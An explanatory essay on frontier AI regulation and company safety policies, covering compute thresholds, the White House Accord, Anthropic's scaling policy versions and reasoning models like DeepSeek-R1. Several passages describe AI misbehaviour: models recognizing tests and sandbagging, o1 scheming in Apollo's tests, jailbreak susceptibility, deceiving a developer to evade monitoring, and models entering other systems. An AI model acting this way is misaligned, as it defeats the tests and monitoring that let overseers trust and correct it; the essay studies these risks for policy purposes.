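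Starting in January 2027, Illinois will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. Of the state's rules, this comes closest to a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, not evidence that the model is safe. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

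In Illinois, fines for more serious violations reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large frontier developers have revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is at most about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. For the largest developers it is negligible, so the state laws depend mainly on publicity and on companies' wish to avoid being caught breaking the law.

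The EU can do more, because the Commission's new powers allow it to restrict a model's sale. It would have to act against a particular model, though, rather than wait for a developer to apply for approval. Companies may also sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act. The code includes a commitment to go ahead with a model's development, release or use only if the company itself judges the systemic risks acceptable.

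### What the rules miss

Some gaps come from the definitions. In California and Illinois, unauthorized access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so these provisions don't require a company to report a theft that causes neither. Most of the test incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, in which models entered other organizations' systems, also seem to fall outside the definition, because nobody reported injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale. An incident would qualify if a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

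The revenue requirement creates another gap, because a well-funded new company with no sales could train the largest model in the world without having to publish a framework or hire an auditor. It would still have to file a basic transparency report and incident reports. Small businesses hardly need this exemption, since few could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

Developers can also build a strong model without exceeding a compute threshold. The state definitions do not mention compute spent on a larger model that writes training text for a smaller one, and none of the thresholds includes the computation a model uses to reason through a problem after training. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, and most of Anthropic's models from 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. The EU can individually designate a strong model that falls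 below its threshold. The state laws give regulators no similar power, although California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether the legislature should update the state's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a rule will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify that it applies.

### The dispute over compute as a trigger

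Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, since newer small models often outperform older large ones. Hooker also argued that governments had no sound basis for choosing a specific threshold, because researchers could not predict which abilities would appear at which scale. The paper concluded that the existing thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail, and recommended that any thresholds governments did use be updated as the field changed and combine compute with other measures of risk.

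Heim and Koessler accept much of this. In their account, compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability and capability tracks risk, but each link is imperfect. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

They reply that a crude measure can still be useful if it triggers only modest duties. This builds on the first-filter view they share with Pistillo and colleagues. They propose that a cheap, imprecise measure such as compute should trigger cheap requirements such as notification and testing, and that a more precise measure such as a capability test can then justify expensive ones. They also say that Hooker misdescribed the existing rules, which already worked mostly this way. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The EU, for instance, requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have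 45 million monthly EU users, without assuming that every platform of that size is harmful.

The reply is persuasive about harmless models that cross the threshold, because further testing clears them at a fairly low cost. It is less persuasive about dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the more precise test. Hooker's criticism therefore still applies to any system that relies on compute alone to find models worth testing, and it applies more strongly to the state laws than to the EU's.

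Neither side claims that a compute count can show whether a particular model is safe to release. They disagree mostly about how bad it is for a threshold to miss some models. Governments can use compute alongside other triggers, so the weaknesses Hooker identified seem a better reason to add triggers than to remove the compute threshold.

The provisional safeguards that Heim and Koessler accept would suit very large training runs. For example, a company might guard the weights of a record-size model throughout training as if it were highly dangerous. It would relax security only after testing, because a theft during testing cannot be undone.

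They also suggest that compute can justify firmer requirements if the threshold is high enough to affect only a few wealthy companies. A threshold that only record-setting training runs reach would meet that condition almost by definition. But none of the laws singles out such runs. California imposes the same duties for the largest model ever trained as for one that barely exceeds 10^26 operations.

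### Fixed lines and moving lines

A fixed threshold covers more models each year because developers keep increasing their training compute. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models such thresholds would cover. They began with the total compute that the industry would use for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40 percent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, about 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

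| Threshold | Released models, April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | | 14–16 a year | 6–35 a year |

The first two rows show all models released by the end of 2028, and the last shows new models in a single year. A regulator that hired enough staff for 30 models could be responsible for more than five times as many.

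These numbers are not forecasts of how many models each law will cover. The total includes models available only in China, for example, and may include image and video generators that the EU does not treat as general-purpose. But it also leaves out some models, because the underlying database lists only notable ones, and the EU's rules can also apply to companies that modify a model. The forecast assumes that compute keeps growing as it has. If developers keep building leading models with less than 10^26 operations, the figure for that threshold will probably be too high.

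A moving threshold would avoid most of the growth in the number of covered models. For example, a government could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023 in the database, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would start at 5 × 10^24, half the EU's. If the largest run grew fourfold a year, the threshold would reach 8 × 10^25 after two years and 3.2 × 10^26, or 32 times the EU's, after three.

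This helps concentrate attention on models whose scale is new. But a model doesn't become safer because a competitor trains a bigger one. In the example, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would no longer be covered in the third year, even if it could help somebody make a weapon, and by then more companies could afford to build one like it. A moving threshold would also be harder to follow, since developers often keep their training compute secret and a company might not know the size of the largest run. A regulator would have to collect the figures and announce the threshold in advance.

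A fixed threshold suits duties that should apply to every model above some level of ability, such as protection against misuse, while a moving threshold suits precautions that depend on nobody having tested a model at that scale before. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities already changes over time because it refers to the most advanced models of the day, but the compute threshold used as a proxy for those capabilities stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it.

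### The White House Accord

Congress has not passed a federal law on frontier models, and since January 2025 the federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models before release (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). An executive order of June 2 led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models. The framework was still secret in September, when *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged the president to publish it. Secrecy may protect sensitive information about tests, but it prevents outsiders from knowing what triggers a review or what happens if a model does badly. The government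 has also asked companies to delay particular models.

The broadest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

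Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four parts of the agreement:

- Each company will use internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattack and from biological and chemical weapons, and will make sure that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team will check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
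- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of these people and oversee the repairs.

The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Mascellino mentions no compute threshold. With only six signatories, the accord has little need for one. Its controls begin during training, before the transparency reports that the states require at release.

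Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The agreement states that governments may eventually turn its measures into law.

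It originally had no deadlines either, but the White House published some on December 3, 2026, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance.

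Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every December deadline and release a new model in January before an auditor had examined anything. The published commitments also omit the safeguards that Illinois will require from 2028, such as a ban on tying an auditor's pay to the result and a duty to publish the findings. The December deadlines still give outsiders something definite to check, and they arrive a year before the Illinois audits begin. How much the auditors can require of a company will depend largely on the minimum standards, which each company is to put in place for itself.

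## Companies schedule safety tests by growth in compute (2023–2026)

The White House Accord leaves companies to write most of their own rules, as the largest developers had been doing since 2023. On September 19 of that year, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities as the models grew, and to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks over the next eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one.

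Anthropic sorted its precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. In 2023, its models were at ASL-2. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half the tasks in a test of whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the model.

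Anthropic had to test a model once it was a certain number of times "larger", measured by compute, than the last model it had tested. It then had to use safeguards based on the test results. The compute trigger is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, except that theirs is a fixed number of operations instead of a ratio.

### Three testing intervals

In December 2023, OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, in which it promised to test models at every doubling of effective compute during a training run (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind announced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and aimed to test at every sixfold increase (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). Anthropic had already chosen to test at every fourfold increase.

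Effective compute counts better methods as well as additional arithmetic. Suppose that a developer uses four times as much compute each year, and that better methods make each operation worth six times as much. Effective compute then grows 4 × 6 = 24-fold a year. The time it takes to grow by a factor of K is

months = 12 × ln(K) / ln(24)

This gives 5.2 months for a fourfold increase. The last column of the table shows how much longer the intervals would be if methods did not improve.

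| Company | Growth between tests | Months between tests at 24-fold annual growth | Months at fourfold annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (December 2023) | 2× | 2.6 | 6 |
| Anthropic (September 2023) | 4× | 5.2 | 12 |
| Google DeepMind (May 2024) | 6× | 6.8 | 15.5 |

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi praised the doubling rule and noted that Anthropic had promised to check only every two doublings.

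Compute grows in jumps because a company trains its largest models one at a time, so some tests have to take place during a training run. If a new model will end up with 24 times the effective compute of the last tested one, it passes the fourfold mark after about 17 percent of the run and the sixteenfold mark after 67 percent. OpenAI's rule would require four tests, the first after 8 percent, and Google DeepMind's would require one, after 25 percent.

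A partly trained model is hard to test because it has not yet had the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. It may therefore do badly at tasks the finished model could manage. Anthropic promised to give such models some of this training before testing them, and acknowledged that it would need to learn how to do this well.

### Measuring effective compute

In 2023 Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It planned to measure this by the model's performance, such as its loss on a test set. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines it more exactly, saying that effective compute has grown K-fold if the new model improves on relevant tasks as much as the old model would have if trained with K times the compute.

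The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 shows how the calculation works. Loss on that curve falls with the 0.05th power of compute, so turning the formula around gives

K = (old loss / new loss)^20

If the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.90, effective compute has grown 2.8-fold. It would reach Anthropic's fourfold trigger at a loss of about 1.87. Because the exponent is large, misjudging the loss by 1 percent changes the estimated growth factor, K, by about 22 percent.

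Anthropic's 2023 trigger was already close to the one Pachocki proposed three years later, except that crossing it led to a test, not a limit on development. It also avoided a weakness of the legal thresholds, because a model that improved through better methods would trigger a test even if its training used no more compute than the last model's.

The measure's result depends on the text used to test the model, because a model can improve faster at writing code than at predicting ordinary prose. By 2025 Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets from fields related to the dangers it was worried about, including coding and science datasets, but it still called the method an open research question.

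The measure also misses most of what happens after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, so a rule based on loss alone would not have required a new test between them. Anthropic knew about this gap and added a rule to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind likewise aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress. These intervals were a crude substitute, but neither company had a way to convert those improvements into compute. As developers came to rely on reinforcement learning, the intervals became more important than compute growth for scheduling tests.

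### The safety buffer

If a company tests only at intervals, a model can become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give a warning while a model still needed six times more effective compute to reach the dangerous level. It deliberately made this safety buffer larger than the fourfold interval between tests.

Suppose a safety test first gives a warning at an effective compute of 1 and the danger begins at 6. In the worst case, a company that tests at fourfold intervals tests a model just below 1, which passes, and gets the warning only at the next test, just below 4. Compute could then grow by a factor of about 1.5 before reaching the danger. At 24-fold annual growth, that leaves between six and seven weeks to finish the tests and decide what to do. With the same buffer, OpenAI's twofold interval would leave about four months, while a sixfold interval would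 leave no time.

Anthropic also set out in advance what it would do if a test gave a warning. If the security measures for the next safety level were ready, the company would turn them on and continue training. If not, it would pause and investigate whether the test had been set too cautiously. If the warning was real, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately and its executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

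The plan depended on knowing how a test score today relates to danger at six times the compute. That is a forecast of a particular ability, which is what developers do worst. Anthropic ran into the problem within a year. In the history of the policy on its website, Anthropic (2026) lists the ways it fell short of the first version, as it reported them in October 2024:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
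- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting good answers, such as letting the model reason in writing or make several attempts.
- In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions.
- The company replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.

Anthropic considered the added risk minimal in every case. For the buffer, it argued that models' abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, though it accepted that it might need numerical predictions later.

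The second version of Anthropic's policy, published that month, extended the calendar interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much further scaling would improve the results. Anthropic explained that quarterly deadlines had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. This seems plausible, and the lapses were small and self-reported, but it is a little uncomfortable that the company doubled the interval after missing a deadline by three days. The fourfold trigger limited the effect of this change, since at 24-fold annual growth it would require a new test in less than six months.

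### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

Anthropic's 2025 policy lists what testers have to show about a model. They begin with automated tests that need few resources, to find out whether the model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through the full process. A model counts as notably more capable if it has at least four times the earlier model's effective compute or has had six months of later improvements. If it meets neither condition, it needs no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, can order it anyway.

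In a threat model, the testers describe who might cause harm, how they would do it, and what stops them now. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. If such people usually fail because they lack practical laboratory skills, a model that can recite textbook biology adds little danger, and testing it on textbook biology will reveal little about the risk. The testers must also argue that they have not overlooked another serious threat.

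Companies then choose tasks that measure the missing skills. In 2023 Anthropic suggested starting with simple tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and running expensive ones only if the model does well. An expensive test might be a trial comparing people working with and without the model. To check whether a model could take over AI research, Anthropic first tests whether it can do a wide range of software jobs that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails these is presumably far from replacing a researcher.

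**Elicitation.** A test is supposed to show what a determined attacker could get from the model. Anthropic assumes that attackers may steal the model's weights or jailbreak it with a prompt that gets around its refusals. It therefore tests versions without safety training and accounts for the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompts a realistic attacker would have.

The missing techniques in Anthropic's 2024 tests mattered more than the missed deadline, because leaving out a basic technique can greatly change a test's result. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts. Someone who makes ten independent attempts and can recognize a correct answer will succeed about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). A tester who allowed only one attempt would underestimate that person's chance of success eightfold.

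The testers informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round, then write a report arguing that the model is far enough below the threshold. If they cannot make the argument, the company treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

This default matters because the evidence is often weak. If 4 of 20 people in a trial succeed at a task without the model and 8 of 20 succeed with it, the model seems to have doubled the success rate, from 20 to 40 percent. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +48 percentage points, so the model could still be either useless or very dangerous. Narrowing the interval to 10 points on either side of the estimate would take about 150 people in each group.

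Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough and whether to release the model. Before going ahead, they share the decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public's interests in the company's decisions. Anthropic aimed to finish all of this within about a month of the model becoming notably more capable.

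### Claude Opus 4 and the inability to rule out danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which it was using for the first time. It had not established that the model could give a science graduate significant help with a weapon, but under its policy, being unable to rule this out was enough reason to apply the safeguards. In a footnote to the policy, the company had anticipated a possibly long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it could not dismiss the risk.

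Anthropic (2026) calls this the "zone of ambiguity" in a post explaining the third version of the policy. By then its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge of biology. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear. Stronger models were also available by the time the studies ended. If effective compute grew 24-fold a year, a model tested in a six-month study would have about a fifth of the newest model's effective compute by the end of the study.

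As part of its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic used classifiers to prevent misuse. These are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic also strengthened its security to prevent theft by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, though not by governments that target the company specifically. It expected this work to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

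Earlier that month, on May 14, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that widespread misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. That is reasonable for this threat. But companies write a standard in advance so that they can't adjust it when the time comes to apply it, and Anthropic adjusted this one at that point.

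Even so, I think the decision about Opus 4 was good. The safeguards did not require a long delay, and Anthropic later described their cost to the company as reasonable. By the break-even calculation for precautions, a low-cost measure needs to reduce the risk only slightly to be worthwhile. Anthropic's safeguards resemble the provisional ones that Heim and Koessler accept, except that Anthropic applied them because of an inconclusive test rather than the amount of training compute.

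A rule like this becomes harder to keep as models improve. If the tests cannot show that Opus 4 is below the threshold, they probably cannot show it for its successors, and sooner or later they will also fail to show that a model is below the next threshold. The safeguards for that level might be far more expensive. Anthropic's post cites a RAND report which found that stopping the most capable governments from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

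In February 2026, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It decided that the model could not, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and replaced its whole safety policy two weeks later.

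### What replaced the intervals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes the fourfold interval. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whatever the size of its models. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research.

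| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to assess | Every 4× effective compute, and every 3 months | 4× effective compute or 6 months of later improvements | Every 3–6 months, and for significantly more capable models |
| Allowance for growth between tests | Sixfold buffer | Informal forecast | No fixed margin |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | Use interim measures; otherwise withdraw the model or pause training | Weigh risks against benefits; delay in certain competitive situations |

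The last row shows the largest change. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the world may be less safe. But it promises to delay development as needed if it has a very capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

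The objection that restraint by one developer only postpones the harm has some force for a company with close rivals, but it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks, the policy at least requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve, and the Risk Report must explain the comparison. The company also remains free to pause when the policy does not require it. It paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

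Dropping the fourfold threshold also has a drawback, because Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly more capable", while outsiders could in principle check whether effective compute had grown fourfold. In practice they never could, because Anthropic did not have to publish its models' effective compute and had not settled how to measure it.

Anthropic's policy still uses growth in effective compute in one place, to illustrate the speed of progress. One sign that AI has begun to automate AI research would be two years of normal progress in a single year. In Anthropic's example, compute and methods each normally improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

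OpenAI has moved toward tying precautions to stages of a model's life. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of dangerous capability, one of which is biology and chemistry. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Path to Astra*, from September, describes the first model the company placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

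Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI concedes that AI developers cannot yet make one as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The proposal covers reinforcement learning, which a loss-based interval misses, and applies however little compute the run adds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, similarly bases the company's precautions on how a model is being used. Models stay in sandboxes (isolated computer environments) during research. OpenAI tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when customers do. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring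 at about 20 percent, which is substantial for a precaution that runs all the time.

Later versions of Google DeepMind's framework rely on capability levels. Version 2.0 describes an "alert threshold" that flags a model so that the company can prepare a response. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of a more recent update, reports that the company has added Tracked Capability Levels. These trigger an assessment when a risk is significant but not yet critical, as Anthropic's buffer was meant to do. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders, whom Anthropic had partly excluded from its own standard in May 2025.

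### What outside testers can check

Companies still run and judge most of these evaluations themselves, and outside groups may get as little access as ARC had to GPT-4. Government testers, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, have an advantage over a company's contractors because their income doesn't depend on the developer's approval.

Anthropic's current policy has good rules for reviews of its Risk Reports. A reviewing organization can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and may publish their disagreements.

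The rules on when a review must happen are weaker. Anthropic has to commission one only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits important information. Reviewers get the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so the company may have made its decision before they respond. Anthropic says it wants the review finished before the board considers the report, and may later require this. Because Risk Reports follow a calendar, customers can use a new model for months before a reviewer examines the full argument for its safety.

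A reviewer who reads a company's report sees only the tests the company chose to run. To check whether staff tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability, the reviewer needs enough time with the model itself, preferably a version without safety training.

### Models that recognize tests

All of these methods assume that a model does its best in a test and behaves as it would anywhere else. A model that recognizes a test could behave better than usual. It could also deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. An early-warning test might then never trigger, and a larger buffer would not help.

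Anthropic anticipated this in 2023, when it wrote that a future misaligned model might notice some kinds of test and conceal its abilities. In its 2026 policy, the company warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists three related limitations: models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, they may have stronger hidden abilities, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Anthropic includes the last of these even though it no longer schedules tests by compute.

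The company replies that it does not rely on tests alone. It argues in the report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also uses monitoring, sandboxes and review of the code the models write, which could catch harmful actions even if a model had passed every test. Monitoring ordinary work is especially useful because a model has less reason to suspect that it is being tested.

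Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If one of them did, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

The Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may well find mistakes this way, but the review is poor evidence on whether Claude is hiding something. Under Anthropic's policy, once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers should examine whether those systems could have manipulated the evidence.

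## Compute becomes a weaker guide to capability (2024–2025)

Companies that scheduled safety tests by compute growth expected their largest models to be their most capable. Several models released between September 2024 and August 2025 did not fit that expectation. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, did better than a larger OpenAI model on most tests of dangerous abilities. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best of them with about a third of the training compute at which the EU's stricter rules apply.

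### GPT-4.5 and the smaller reasoning models

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview on February 27, 2025. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) described it as the company's largest language model but "not a frontier model", because it brought no frontier abilities that earlier reasoning models lacked. The card does not give the model's training compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, implies total training compute of roughly 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would exceed every threshold that governments had written into law for general models.

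OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous abilities throughout training, then on early versions that had received some further training, and finally on the version it launched. METR had access to an earlier version for seven days and saw some of OpenAI's results. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, ran six tests of scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue a goal. METR warned that testing a finished model gives only limited assurance that it is safe.

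OpenAI reused hard prompts from the red-teaming of two smaller systems, the reasoning model o3-mini and a research tool called deep research, instead of organizing a new round of human red-teaming. It chose these prompts because models still failed many of them. Reusing them saved effort, but prompts written to break smaller models are a poor way to find weaknesses that appear only at a larger scale.

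OpenAI's safety advisers rated GPT-4.5 as Medium risk overall, with Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. A month earlier, according to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, o3-mini had become the first model to reach Medium for autonomy, because it was better at coding and research engineering. A company that set precautions by model size would have applied fewer to o3-mini than to GPT-4.5, even though o3-mini had the higher autonomy rating.

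The table compares GPT-4.5 with deep research, which runs on the reasoning model o3.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems | 38% | 68% |
| Computer tasks related to fraud and acquiring resources | 40% | 78% |
| Freelance programming jobs | 20% | 46% |
| Correcting errors in laboratory protocols | 18% | 28% |
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | 72% | 72% |
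| Tricking another model into saying a codeword | 72% | 24% |

On the laboratory protocols, GPT-4.5 also scored below o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, which got 24 percent. GPT-4.5 performed between o1 and the older GPT-4o on METR's quick tests of autonomy, and slightly better than o1 at freelance programming. It took no scheming actions in three of Apollo's six tests, while o1 schemed in all six. But GPT-4.5 was easier to jailbreak. Against the most effective tenth of a standard set of jailbreaks, it scored 0.34 for safe behaviour, compared with 0.87 for o1.

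The extra pretraining did improve the model. GPT-4.5 correctly answered 78 percent of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 55 percent for o1, and it scored highest on OpenAI's persuasion tests. tmychow used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much a tenfold increase in pretraining compute should help, and GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that trend predicted. But reasoning training could now produce many of the same improvements with less compute.

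OpenAI seems to have drawn that conclusion itself. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5 as a disaster because it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks even though it took less compute to train, according to an Epoch AI estimate that September.

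Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, whose scores for these models appear below. The compute figures are outside estimates.

| Model | Released | Index score | Uncertainty range | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 | Unpublished |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | 135.2–141.2 | About 3.3 × 10^24, plus RL |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 141.0 | 135.7–142.8 | Unpublished |
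| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 | 131.4–139.3 | About 3–6 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Reference point | Less than GPT-4.5 |

The ranges for GPT-4.5 and R1 overlap, so the index does not show that R1 was better. But the two models scored similarly despite a roughly hundredfold difference in pretraining compute.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model of its own, DeepSeek-V3. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and that DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives

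6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the procedure. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and a simple program rewarded it for matching the known solution or writing code that ran correctly, and for using the required format. DeepSeek gave the first version, R1-Zero, no examples of good reasoning, but it learned to check its work, try different strategies, and stop and reconsider. Its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected examples, including about 800,000 in one round.

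This reasoning stage added only about 5 percent to the compute used for V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, and creating fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.7 million for V3, which used 2,048 chips of the same type for 55 days.

The EU's rules and the state laws would count this work but understate its importance, since 5 percent more compute barely moves a model toward a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could match the result with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. The saving varies by task,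 and Epoch AI based the estimate on limited data.

The mismatch may be temporary. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers were increasing the compute they used for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If reasoning training starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months at that rate, and further growth would then require much more total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned to use reinforcement learning at that scale.

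### More computation at the time of use

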